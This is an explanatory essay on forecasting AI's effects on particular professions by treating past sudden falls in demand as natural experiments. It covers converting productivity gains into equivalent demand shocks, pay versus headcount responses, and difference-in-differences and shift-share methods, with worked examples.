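# Using sudden demand shocks as natural experiments for forecasting AI's effects on jobs

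## What a sudden fall in demand can tell us about AI and jobs

Demand for a profession's work sometimes drops sharply for reasons unrelated to the skill of its members. In the spring of 2020, hospitals and clinics cancelled non-urgent procedures, and many radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images), surgeons and dentists suddenly had much less to do. Economists study such episodes because they show what happens when a profession has more people than its work requires, including whose hours are cut, whose pay falls, who loses a job and who never gets one. Artificial intelligence (AI) could put a profession in much the same position. If software lets radiologists read twice as many scans in a day, and other doctors order no more scans than before, radiologists have half as much to do. Forecasters therefore look to past falls in demand for clues about how AI will affect jobs.

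### Why direct evidence is thin

In mid-2026 the median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which collects predictions from an online forecasting community, had overall US employment up 1 percent in 2027 and down 4 percent in 2035. A figure for the whole workforce is little help to a medical student choosing a specialty, or to a hospital deciding how many radiologists to train. They need to know what happens to one profession when its output per hour rises by half, or doubles, within a few years. They also need to know which outcome a forecast covers, because pay, hours, job stability and employment are separate targets, as Lee (2026) points out in *Position*. These outcomes also move at different speeds. A tool saves time on a task at once, while employers may take years to reorganise the work around it.

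It is hard to forecast AI's effects on jobs by extrapolating from professions that already use it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies, calls the evidence on AI's present effects "inconclusive", and the models change so fast that even a sound finding about the current ones could soon be obsolete. There is also no single date that divides the labour market into before and after AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) calls the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 a "faulty natural experiment". Language models were improving before the release and kept improving after it, and employers hire partly on what they expect AI to do later.

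Official projections do not fill the gap. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment ten years ahead for about 800 occupations, assuming that productivity will grow much as it has in the past. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, updated in August 2026, defends this assumption on the grounds that it has generally held up, partly because employers take time to fit new technology into their business. The agency adjusts for AI, but conservatively. A method that extends historical trends is of little use for forecasting what would happen if output per hour doubled in five years, which means growth of about 15 percent a year.

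When Joseph Briggs of the bank Goldman Sachs revised his projection for AI, he drew on the record of earlier automation layoffs, which companies have tended to save for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Forecasters can also use sudden falls in demand, which are better evidence in one respect because they isolate what a profession does when the work disappears.

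### Half the scans, or half the time per scan

Suppose the doctors at a hospital order 100 scans a day and a radiologist needs six minutes to read each, which adds up to ten hours of reading. The reading would take five hours if the doctors ordered only 50 scans, or if they still ordered 100 but AI cut the time per scan to three minutes. The hours needed are the number of scans multiplied by the time per scan, so halving either one halves the total.

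The case with 50 scans is a demand shock, a sudden change in demand for a profession's output that is caused by something outside the profession. For example, when a city closes its conference centre for repairs, the caterers who served it suffer a demand shock. The case with three-minute readings is a productivity gain, a rise in output per hour of human work. Every productivity gain has an equivalent fall in demand, which is the fall that would reduce the need for labour by the same amount if productivity had not changed. Doubling output per hour is equivalent to demand falling by one half, and raising it by 50% is equivalent to demand falling by one third.

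BLS considers changes in both demand and productivity when it projects employment. Its table of the factors behind the projections lists "demand change" for sales managers at car dealers, because online sales reduce the need for showroom staff. It lists "productivity change" for insurance underwriters, because computers will process more of the applications. BLS expects both occupations to shrink as a share of their industry's jobs.

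The analogy works for hours but less well for money. When doctors order half as many scans, the hospital loses the income from the other half. When AI halves the reading time, the hospital still sells 100 scans, and the saving goes to the hospital, the radiologists, or, if the price falls, patients and insurers. A lower price may also lead doctors to order more scans, which would restore some of the lost hours, or conceivably all of them. Past demand shocks don't include this rebound, so they are poor evidence on how much AI will reduce work, though they are good evidence on how people respond when there is less of it.

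### Natural experiments and exposure

Demand shocks are useful to researchers when they are natural experiments. A natural experiment is an event that changes conditions for some people and not for others, for reasons unrelated to their prospects, so that a researcher can compare the two groups. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2021) on that year's economics award gives a well-known example. In the early 1990s New Jersey raised its minimum hourly wage from $4.25 to $5.05, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not change its own. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared employment at fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania. Because the two areas had similar labour markets, they could use Pennsylvania to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise.

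A shock's effects are also easier to measure when it is large and sudden. The first weeks of the pandemic disrupted work so severely that researchers could answer many questions without sophisticated statistics, according to *Labor market impacts*, a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The paper suggests that AI's effects may look less like the pandemic's and more like those of the internet or of trade with China, which took years to show and were obscured by other events.

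A natural experiment also shows the effect only on people whose behaviour the event changed. A law that lets pupils leave school at 16 makes hardly any difference to those who were always going to university, so we learn little about them by studying it. Similarly, a fall in scan orders may show how radiologists respond when a hospital pays them per scan, but not how salaried radiologists would respond.

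Researchers identify the workers a shock could affect by measuring exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work the shock or the technology touches. Anthropic gives the example of teachers. AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so teachers are less exposed than people who could do their whole job remotely. *AI versus the China Shock*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, measures exposure to trade by the growth of Chinese imports as a share of an industry's output. For AI, it uses the share of an occupation's tasks that AI, perhaps with additional software, could cut to half the time or less. If every task in an occupation qualified and its workers used AI for all of them, they could produce the same output in half the hours or less.

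That condition is very uncertain. Brookings distinguishes exposure from usage, which is how much people in an occupation already use AI, and some clerical jobs rank high on exposure but low on usage. BLS now publishes its own ratings in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. According to the technology news site TechInformed, the agency warns against reading them as forecasts of employment, wages or the replacement of workers. Exposure ratings measure which jobs a shock hits but don't predict how the people in them will respond.

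### Hours, jobs and pay

A profession can respond to a fall in demand in several ways, which economists call margins of adjustment. Suppose demand for lessons halves in a town with ten driving instructors. Each instructor can teach fewer hours. The driving school can cut the hourly rate, lay off some instructors or stop taking on trainees. Older instructors can retire early, others can move to a town with more learners, and a few might start teaching lorry drivers instead. These margins are hours, pay, layoffs, entry, exit, relocation and a change in the services the profession sells. Most professions use several at once. When scan volumes fell in 2020, one private radiology practice shortened its opening hours and paid its radiologists by the unit of work, according to *Private radiology practices hit hard by COVID-19*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

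A forecast that tracks only one margin, such as the number of jobs, can be badly wrong. Say each of the ten instructors worked 40 hours a week at $30 an hour before the number of lessons halved.

| | People | Hours each | Hourly pay | Weekly pay per person | Total weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 40 | $30 | $1,200 | $12,000 |
| Everyone works half a week | 10 | 20 | $30 | $600 | $6,000 |
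| Five instructors lose their jobs | 5 | 40 | $30 | $1,200 | $6,000 |
| Half a week, and a lower rate | 10 | 20 | $24 | $480 | $4,800 |

The profession loses the same number of hours and the same total pay in the second and third rows. The number of people employed stays the same if the instructors share the loss, but falls by half if five of them lose their jobs. Pay per person halves in the first case and stays the same in the second, so either measure can mislead on its own. Average pay can even rise after layoffs if the school lets its lowest-paid instructors go, although nobody has gotten a raise.

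When Anthropic's economists look for AI's effects on jobs, they track unemployment above other outcomes. They do so because it most directly captures harm, as an unemployed person wants a job and has not found one. This is a reasonable choice, but measured unemployment in a profession would hardly rise if employers responded to AI by shortening the work week. It would also hardly rise if they stopped hiring, since many young people looking for a first job have no previous occupation for the survey to record.

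Limits on entry to a profession can also determine whether a fall in demand reduces employment or wages. The LessWrong essay *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* makes this point in a footnote. When the number of radiologists is artificially limited, a fall in demand need not change how many of them work, and we would expect it to lower their wages instead. Someone who checked only the number employed would miss this effect.

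### Three kinds of shock

The cancellations of procedures in 2020 were sudden, came from outside the professions concerned and hit highly trained people whose work AI may also change. They can show what happens to hours, pay and layoffs in the first weeks and months, but not much about careers, because the fall in demand was brief. AuntMinnie's *Asians, Hispanics miss out on imaging during pandemic* (2021) describes a Boston hospital group where non-urgent care resumed in June and July, and few people leave a medical specialty because of a few months of reduced work. Longer falls in demand for heart surgery and for dental work can provide some of the missing evidence about careers.

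From the 1990s onwards, Chinese imports took sales from American factories, mostly for good. Researchers can learn from what happened to the workers how people leave an industry, whether they move and how losing their jobs affects them over many years. But their experience may not be a good guide to what would happen to radiologists. EIG argues that AI will affect workers who are better educated, better paid and more evenly spread across the country than the factory workers were, and that forecasters who expect a repeat of the trade shock have drawn the wrong lesson from it.

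Earlier technologies, such as automatic telephone exchanges, digital X-rays and cash machines, are the closest in kind to AI, because they raised output per worker and let prices and orders respond. Their effect on jobs also depends on how many of a worker's tasks they cover. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, contrast the automatic switching that displaced telephone operators, which covered their tasks broadly, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The expenses tool would free the economists to spend more time on the rest of their job, and might even raise demand for them. Employers adopted these earlier technologies where they expected them to be profitable, often over decades, so their effects are harder to separate from whatever else was happening in those firms than the effects of a change imposed from outside.

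Differences in speed complicate all of these comparisons. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) models automation that eventually displaces the same number of workers whether it spreads quickly or slowly. Because instructors and training places are limited, faster displacement lengthens the queue for retraining, and some workers who would have retrained leave the labour force instead. A past shock as large as AI's can therefore still be a poor guide to AI's effects if it took fifteen years and AI takes four.

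### From a past shock to a forecast

To forecast AI's effects on a profession from a sudden fall in demand, researchers need to know how the profession absorbed the shock and whether it would absorb AI the same way. Good data can largely answer the first question, but the second depends on why people responded as they did. A clinic might keep its receptionists on half pay because it expects its patients back in June, but it has no such reason when software takes over the appointments. A cap on training places, on the other hand, limits the number of doctors whatever the cause of the slump. A response carries over if we should expect it, with the same sign and a similar size, when AI takes over the work. Brookings asks researchers to be open about which historical experiences they consider useful, and here that means giving a reason for each response they carry over.

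A forecaster can work through the problem in six steps.

1. Convert the expected productivity gain into an equivalent fall in demand, allowing for any extra orders that lower prices bring.
2. Choose a past shock that resembles it in size, speed and duration, along with a group that the shock missed.
3. Read the evidence on every margin of adjustment, including the people who never entered the profession.
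4. Test which of those responses carry over to AI, by asking what caused each one and whether that cause would still be there.
5. Compute the forecast for hours, pay and numbers from the responses that survive, with a range wide enough to reflect the doubtful ones.
6. Check the result against what has happened since 2022 in occupations that use AI, bearing in mind that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom moved the same figures.

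## Converting a productivity gain into an equivalent fall in demand

Extra orders at a lower price restore some of the hours that a productivity gain saves, so the equivalent fall in demand is smaller than it would be if orders stayed the same. To calculate the difference, a forecaster needs to know how far the price falls and how strongly customers respond.

### From output per hour to hours of work

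The hours of labour a profession needs, L, are its output Q divided by its output per hour A:

L = Q/A

A rise in A also makes each unit cheaper to produce. If software lets an accountancy firm prepare 2 tax returns an hour instead of 1.5, and its staff earn $60 an hour, the labour in one return costs $30 instead of $40. Pass-through, φ (phi), is the percentage fall in the price customers face when labour cost per unit of output falls by one percent. It is 0 if the firm leaves its fees unchanged and 1 if fees fall in the same proportion as labour cost. Even with fierce competition, φ can be below 1, because fees also cover rent, insurance and software licences. When wages make up 40 percent of a firm's costs and the firm passes on the whole saving, φ is about 0.4.

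The customers' response is the price elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), the percentage rise in quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose output per hour rises by one percent and hourly pay stays the same. Labour cost per unit falls by one percent, the price falls by φ percent, and customers buy φ × ε percent more. Each unit takes one percent less time, so the hours needed change by φε percent minus one percent. In general:

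change in L = (φε − 1) × change in A

Both changes here are in logarithms, because successive percentage changes cannot simply be added. A 50 percent rise followed by a 50 percent fall leaves a quantity 25 percent below where it started. One log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, which is about one percent for small changes. Doubling a quantity raises it by 69 log points and halving it lowers it by the same amount, so the two cancel. Log points and percentages differ more for larger changes. A fall of 20 log points is a fall of 18 percent, and a rise of 40 log points is a rise of 49 percent.

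The table converts three productivity gains into the change in demand that would have the same effect on the hours needed.

| Gain in output per hour | φε = 0 | φε = 0.5 | φε = 1 | φε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | −12% | −6% | none | +6% |
| 50% | −33% | −18% | none | +22% |
| 100% | −50% | −29% | none | +41% |

Doubling productivity is equivalent to losing half the customers only when φε is 0, meaning that the price does not change or customers do not respond when it does. When φε is 0.5, doubling productivity is equivalent to losing 29 percent of customers, so a past slump that halved demand would be too severe a comparison. When φε is above 1, the profession needs more labour than before, and no past slump is a good match.

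### How strongly customers respond

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derived a special case of this formula to explain why American factory jobs grew alongside productivity for decades and then shrank. He assumed competitive markets where price equals labour cost per unit, so φ is 1 and only ε matters. Jobs then grow with productivity when ε is above 1 and shrink when it is below. He estimated ε for three industries, near the start and end of their histories, and described the results as very rough.

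| | Early estimate of ε | Late estimate of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

His explanation is that people have many possible uses for cloth and value each one differently. When cloth was expensive, most families bought only what they needed most, so when the price fell they bought more for other uses, such as a second set of clothes or curtains. Once cloth was cheap, families already had nearly all they wanted. In the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the total amount of work grew, though a larger and richer population accounts for part of the rise in consumption. The industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, with imports responsible for some of the later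 losses.

The elasticity ε can change during the forecast period. If AI cuts the price of a service slightly, the customers who respond are those who could almost afford it already. If it cuts the price by 80 percent, the last part of the cut may bring in hardly anyone new. In that case, an elasticity measured on small price changes will overstate the extra work created by a very large productivity gain.

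Forecasters have few measured elasticities for individual professions, so *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), written for OpenAI, used one of the company's language models to estimate them. For each of more than 900 occupations, the model estimated how much more of the occupation's output customers would want over two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent and quality stayed the same. It put ε at 0.8 for home health aides and between 0.3 and 0.45 for teachers, and it rated demand for the work of software developers and graphic designers among the most responsive to price.

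Richmond acknowledges that these elasticities are a language model's guesses and calls elasticity the least directly observed part of the framework. He considers them largely consistent with published research, but one study he compares them with found an elasticity of 0.72 for Wisconsin teachers. With full pass-through, a 10 percent productivity gain would cut the need for teachers by about 3 percent using the Wisconsin figure and by 5 or 6 percent using the model's. Forecasters who rely on such estimates should run the calculation for a wide range of φε and report how much the result changes.

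### When AI speeds up part of the job

Forecasters also need a figure for A, and studies of AI usually measure something else, the time it saves on particular tasks. Suppose AI makes a share s of working time k times faster. Work that used to take one hour now takes (1 − s) for the unaffected part and s/k for the rest, so output per hour rises by the factor

1/(1 − s + s/k)

If AI makes half of a job three times faster, output per hour rises by a factor of 1.5. Even if AI did that half instantly, output would only double, because the other half would take as long as before. Faster scan reading therefore raises a radiologist's total output by less than it raises their reading speed if they also advise surgeons and carry out procedures.

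According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most experiments in real workplaces find productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent on the tasks they study, and controlled studies usually find gains of 20 to 60 percent. A 30 percent gain on tasks that fill half the working day raises output per hour by 13 percent. If φε is 0.5, that is equivalent to a 6 percent fall in demand.

The task-share formula describes a job whose tasks come in fixed proportions, as when every patient needs both an examination and a written report. Cunningham (2026) shows in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* that the formula gives the smallest gain we should expect from a given speed-up. People who can choose their tasks will shift time to the ones AI has made faster, which raises their output by more. For a fivefold speed-up of tasks that took 10 percent of the day, the gain is 8.7 percent with a fixed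 mix of tasks and 17.5 percent if people keep giving each task the same share of their time. It reaches 40 percent if the tasks are good substitutes for one another.

Time-use data collected before a profession adopted AI are also a safer source for s than data collected afterward. Suppose a survey finds that workers now spend 10 minutes out of every 100 on tasks that AI makes five times faster. If those tasks were always part of the job, they used to take 50 minutes, so the workers now do 140 minutes' worth of their old work in 100, a gain of 40 percent. The gain is smaller if people took the tasks on only because AI made them quick. Cunningham gives the example of literature reviews, which might take him five minutes a day with ChatGPT and eight hours without it. The same calculation would show his output doubling, but he would not have spent eight hours a day on literature reviews. He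 suspects that most measured time savings are partly of this kind.

Two professions with the same overall productivity gain can fare differently, depending on how the gain is spread across their tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues studied American firms from 2010 to 2023 using workers' CVs and job postings. In the February 2025 version, a one-standard-deviation increase in the average exposure of an occupation's tasks to AI cut its share of the firm's employment by about 14 percent. At the same average exposure, a one-standard-deviation increase in how unevenly exposure was spread across tasks raised the share by 8 percent, because workers could shift their effort to tasks AI had not affected. The estimates changed in later versions, but Hampole and colleagues still report both effects and modest changes in overall employment.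 Schmidt and colleagues found the same pattern in twentieth-century census data, which suggests it is not specific to AI. The conversion formula will tend to overstate the loss of work where AI takes over one narrow task and the rest of the job can expand.

### Lower pay or fewer people

The formula for L holds hourly pay constant, but pay tends to fall when a profession has more people than work. How much of the loss appears as lower pay and how much as fewer people working depends on the labour supply elasticity, η (eta). This is the percentage change in the number of people working in a profession when its pay changes by one percent.

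Call the shift in labour demand at unchanged pay z, so that z = (φε − 1) × change in A. A one percent pay cut lowers labour cost per unit, which lowers the price and raises the hours needed by φε percent. It also reduces the number of people in the profession by η percent. Each one percent cut therefore closes the gap between people and work by η + φε percent, and pay keeps falling until the gap is gone:

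change in pay = z/(η + φε)

change in numbers = ηz/(η + φε)

The same formulas hold for an ordinary demand shock, with z as the size of the fall, so a past slump can help us forecast AI's effects. If a profession's pay absorbed most of a slump, its η is probably low, and pay should also absorb most of an equivalent productivity gain.

In a hypothetical profession of 1,000 people with φε = 0.5, AI raises output per hour by 40 log points (49 percent), which is roughly what happens when half the work becomes three times faster. Then z = (0.5 − 1) × 0.40 = −0.20, equivalent to an 18 percent fall in demand.

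| η | Change in pay | Change in numbers | People remaining | Change in the profession's total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −33 log points (−28%) | −3 log points (−3%) | 967 | −31% |
| 0.3 | −25 log points (−22%) | −8 log points (−7%) | 928 | −28% |
| 2 | −8 log points (−8%) | −16 log points (−15%) | 852 | −21% |
| 3.8 | −5 log points (−5%) | −18 log points (−16%) | 838 | −20% |

At η = 0.1, the number of people hardly changes even though pay drops by more than a quarter. At η = 2, pay falls by 8 percent and about 150 people leave or never join. Total pay falls further when people stay, because φε is below 1 and their lower pay attracts too little extra work to make up for it. These headcounts assume an unchanged working week, and fewer people will leave if the profession shortens it.

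The values 0.3 and 3.8 come from Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique (2025), in *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous*. They inferred each occupation's η from how often West German men in full-time work moved into and out of it. The average was 2.1. The lowest value, 0.3, was for physicians, dentists, vets and pharmacists, and the highest, 3.8, was for nursery teachers and child nurses. Between 1985 and 2010, demand for doctors and pharmacists rose strongly, and their pay grew much faster than their numbers.

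The figure for doctors may not apply when demand falls. Long training and licensing limit how fast the profession can grow, but how fast it shrinks depends on how many doctors retire or leave and how many students still apply. The response also changes over time. Few dentists can change career within a year, so η starts near zero and grows as older members retire and young people choose other careers. A forecast for 2028 should therefore use a lower η than one for 2040, with more of the loss falling on pay.

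Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found signs that pay moved first after the release of ChatGPT, although it rose rather than fell. Weekly earnings in the more exposed occupations increased by about $89 relative to others, in 2010 prices, while unemployment hardly changed. They conclude that AI raised demand for these workers and that few people could switch occupation quickly enough to meet it. The size of the rise is doubtful because the survey they used changed how it records the highest earnings in April 2024. That change alone could raise measured pay in well-paid occupations, and the sharpest increases came in 2024 and 2025.

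### Who keeps the saving

A productivity gain leaves behind far more money than the equivalent fall in demand. Suppose the 1,000 people in the invented profession each earn $100,000 a year and customers pay $200 million for their work. Prices are now fixed and customers buy the same amount as before, so φε is 0 and the 49 percent productivity gain is equivalent to demand falling by about a third.

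| | Before | Demand falls by a third | Output per hour rises by 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay | $200m | $134m | $200m |
| Full-time people needed | 1,000 | 670 | 670 |
| Cost of their labour at the old pay | $100m | $67m | $67m |
| Left for other costs and profit | $100m | $67m | $133m |

After the fall in demand, employers cannot keep all 1,000 people on full pay without using money needed for rent and equipment. After the productivity gain they can, and they could also shorten the working week by a third without cutting anyone's yearly pay. Or they could dismiss 330 people and keep the $33 million. The technology does not determine which of these happens, and past slumps cannot show which to expect, because they produced no savings to divide.

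The effect on hourly pay depends heavily on who owns the output. The formulas above describe people who sell their hours to an employer at a market rate, and they predict that hourly pay will fall. By contrast, a partnership of doctors that charges a fixed fee per patient keeps the whole saving, so its members earn 49 percent more per hour, at least until insurers notice and cut the fee.

Some evidence suggests that owners have so far taken more than their usual share of income. *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) uses records covering nearly all US employers to compare how output and jobs changed in industries and states with more and less exposure to AI. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure raised output by 7 percent, and the results suggest that AI reduced labour's share of income. Workers can still be better off when their share falls if total income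 grows enough.

### Where the formula breaks down

The conversion assumes that AI makes a service cheaper without changing its quality. If AI makes a diagnosis more accurate or a contract ready the same day, people may want more of the service even at the same price. A forecaster can add this effect as a term, q, so that z = (φε − 1) × change in A + q. In the invented profession, a q of 20 log points, meaning 22 percent more demand at every price, would cancel the loss of work. If customers distrust work done with AI, q is negative. The elasticities Richmond collected hold quality constant, so they leave this effect out.

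When a profession has more customers than it can serve, its output depends on its capacity, so price elasticity is also of little use for predicting the effect of a productivity gain. Suppose 1,000 people can serve 100,000 clients a year and 120,000 ask for help. The first 20 percent of extra productivity would not reduce hours worked, even if prices stayed the same. A one-off backlog offers less protection because it only delays the loss until the profession clears it. Unmet demand is one reason to expect more orders when a service becomes quicker, as happened with imaging after hospitals adopted digital X-rays.

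People also find new uses for a profession's time. Bessen notes that the number of paralegals, who do much of the searching through legal documents, rose while the market for software that does this searching boomed. He adds that past predictions of technological unemployment reliably missed major new applications. Forecasters can't quantify uses that nobody has thought of, but leaving them out makes a long-range forecast too pessimistic.

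The formula fails where AI replaces the worker entirely. A is output per hour of human work, so it is defined only if production still needs some human work. Historically, this has been a safe assumption. Bessen looked at the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. He still limited his argument to the next ten or twenty years, because AI might later replace many more occupations entirely, and demand for their output would then no longer protect those jobs.

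*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) accordingly sets two conditions for cheaper work to create more jobs (the Jevons paradox). Demand must respond strongly to price, and technology must be hard to substitute for people. Along these lines, Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose 4 percent where AI probably needs a human collaborator but did not change significantly where it can do the tasks alone.

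*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can hire AI workers as well as people. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, although Bessen's rule would predict more jobs. It rises by only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and by 0.3 points at 8, because firms then expand enough to take on AI without dismissing many people. AI does about a third of the work at all three elasticities. A simulation cannot establish the real threshold, but a forecaster who expects AI to handle whole cases unaided should not treat φε = 1 as the break-even point.

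## Choosing a past shock and isolating its effect

Suppose the conversion gives an equivalent fall in demand of 18 percent. The forecaster needs a past episode in which a profession lost about that much work, and a way to separate the loss's effect on its members from everything else that happened to them in the same years.

### What makes a shock usable

The cause of the shock has to lie outside the profession. If a town's surveyors lose clients because their work was poor, their later pay reflects the poor work as well as the lost clients, and no statistical method can fully separate the two. The spread of a technology usually fails this test. As Lee points out, labour shortages and rising wages can lead firms to invest in AI, so the professions that adopt it early may already have been short of workers.

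The researcher should measure the size of the shock in units of work, weighted by the time each unit takes. Revenue is a poor substitute because it mixes prices with quantities. Unweighted counts can mislead too. Suppose a clinic sees 50 routine patients for 10 minutes each and 50 complicated ones for 30 minutes each. If the routine patients stop coming, visits fall by half but hours of work fall by only a quarter.

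The shock should start sharply, so it is clear which months came before it. If a conference centre announces two years ahead that it will close, some caterers will have left by the closing date, and a comparison that starts on that date will miss them. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in their guide *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, date an event from its announcement if people respond to the announcement.

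Isolating the effect also requires a comparison group whose work the shock did not affect, and records of pay, hours and headcount for both groups. Payroll data usually omit the self-employed, so they can miss the partners who own a practice and absorb much of its loss.

Finally, the records must run long enough to show changes in how many people enter the occupation and retire from it. A doctor's training takes a decade or more, so a drop in applications in the first year of a slump won't reduce the number of practising doctors until many years later. Few shocks meet all six criteria, so forecasters often have to combine a sharp, short shock with a slower, longer one.

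### Difference-in-differences when shocks arrive at different times

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one, as Card and Krueger did with restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Many shocks reach different places in different years, which complicates the choice of comparison group. Suppose three cities have conference centres. City A's closes at the start of 2015, City B's at the start of 2017, and City C's stays open. The table gives caterers' average weekly hours in each city.

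| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A (closes 2015) | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 |
| City B (closes 2017) | 36 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| City C (stays open) | 38 | 37 | 36 | 35 |

Between 2014 and 2015, caterers' weekly hours fell by five in City A and by one in City C, so the closure reduced hours in City A by four a week in its first year. Using City B, which had had no closure by 2015, as the comparison gives the same estimate. By 2017 the loss in City A had grown to 12 hours a week, as contracts signed before the closure ran out.

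Caterers in City B lost five hours between 2016 and 2017, while those in City C lost one, so the closure in City B also cut four hours in its first year. A researcher who compared City B with City A over that year would find that both lost five hours and conclude that the closure in City B had no effect. City A is a bad comparison because its own closure was still cutting hours.

When a shock reached different places at different times, economists for years estimated its effect with a single regression that allowed each place its own average and each year its own common change. This regression sometimes compares newly affected places with places the shock had already reached, so it can get even the sign wrong when effects grow over time. Newer methods compare each affected group only with groups the shock has not yet reached. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*,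 re-ran 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers with both the old and newer methods. The sign changed in 12 to 15 percent of comparisons, but much of this was noise. He puts the chance that the old regression gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at 0.7 to 2.4 percent. A forecaster therefore has little reason to discard an otherwise good study just because it used the old method, but should be more careful where people left the profession gradually.

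All of these calculations assume parallel trends, meaning that without the shock, the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. The groups can start at different levels, but whether their trends are parallel can depend on the unit. If hourly pay grows by 3 percent a year in a profession that earns $30 and in one that earns $60, the trends are parallel in percentages but not in dollars.

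Nobody can observe what would have happened without the shock, so researchers check whether the groups moved together beforehand. Cities B and C both lost an hour a year from 2014 to 2016, which is reassuring. In real data the check is often much less informative. Baker and colleagues study how death rates changed when some US states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, in 2014. From 2013 to 2014, deaths per 100,000 adults aged 20 to 64 rose by 3.7 in the states that expanded and by 6.3 in those that did not, so the estimated effect was 2.6 fewer deaths per 100,000. None of the differences in earlier trends was statistically significant, but in one earlier year the two groups' changes differed by about four deaths per 100,000. If the groups could have diverged by that much again in 2014, the true effect could be anywhere from 6.6 fewer deaths to 1.4 more,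 before allowing for sampling error.

A range based on the largest gap seen before the shock is more useful to a forecaster than a statement that the earlier trends "look parallel". The range has to widen with time, because an estimate for the fifth year after a shock assumes that the trends would otherwise have stayed parallel for all five years. Evidence on entry and retirement, which change slowly, is therefore the least secure, though it is the most valuable for forecasting careers.

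### When the comparison group feels the shock

Parallel trends don't prevent bias if the shock spreads to the comparison group. Butts (2021) distinguishes two resulting errors in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*. The comparison group no longer shows what would have happened without the shock, and the affected group's losses include the effects of neighbouring places' shocks as well as its own.

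Spillovers can make the estimate too small or too large. If caterers from City A start competing for jobs in City C and each caterer there loses an extra hour in 2015, the estimated loss in A shrinks from four hours to three. If organisers instead move their events to City C and hours there rise by one, the estimate grows to six. Researchers who know the direction of the bias can still use the result. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) describes published studies in which researchers argue that spillovers shrank their estimate and so treat it as a lower bound. Researchers can also drop nearby places from the comparison group, but if they drop too many, few similar places remain, and if they drop too few, the group still includes some that the shock has affected.

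Spillovers between occupations can also distort the estimate. Suppose 100 people leave an occupation of 1,000 and all find work in a comparison occupation of the same size. The first shrinks by 10 percent and the second grows by 10 percent, so the measured gap is 20 percentage points, although nobody is out of work. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, give this as a reason why comparisons of more and less AI-exposed occupations can exaggerate the relative decline.

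### Shift-share designs

Some shocks reach every place at once, so no group is untouched, but they hit some places harder than others. A shift-share design uses these differences. It takes the national change in each industry (the shift), weights it by that industry's importance in a given place (the share), and adds up the results:

z = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₖgₖ

Here z is the shock predicted for one place, each s is an industry's share there, and each g is that industry's national change. For example, accountants in two towns might have clients from different industries.

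| Client industry | National change in demand for accounting | Share of work in Northtown | Share of work in Southtown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | −30% | 40% | 10% |
| Retail | −10% | 20% | 20% |
| Hospitals | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| Predicted shock | | −14% | −5% |

Northtown's predicted fall in demand is 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 14 percent, which is 9 points more than Southtown's. If the number of accountants then falls by 8 percent in Northtown and 3.5 percent in Southtown, the 4.5-point difference implies that each extra one-point fall in demand reduced the number of accountants by about 0.5 percent. A real study would fit this relationship across hundreds of places. Researchers use national changes because local ones would partly reflect local conditions, such as a shortage of accountants in Northtown.

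Economists disagree about what must be true for such an estimate to be causal. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020), in *Bartik Instruments* (another name for shift-share measures), argue that the usual design relies on the shares to identify the effect. In their view, the calculation combines several difference-in-differences comparisons, one per industry, and each needs parallel trends. For example, without the shock, employment of accountants in towns with many construction clients must have followed the same trend as elsewhere. The assumption fails if a housing slump also made households in those towns stop paying for tax advice.

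Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2018), in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, show that the estimate can be sound even if the shares are related to other local conditions. The national shocks must fall on industries as if at random, and there must be many of them. Even if Northtown is unusual in many ways, places like it would not be hit harder on average if a lottery decided which of 200 industries lost orders. They also prove that the usual estimate is numerically identical to one from a regression across industries that uses the shocks as the source of variation.

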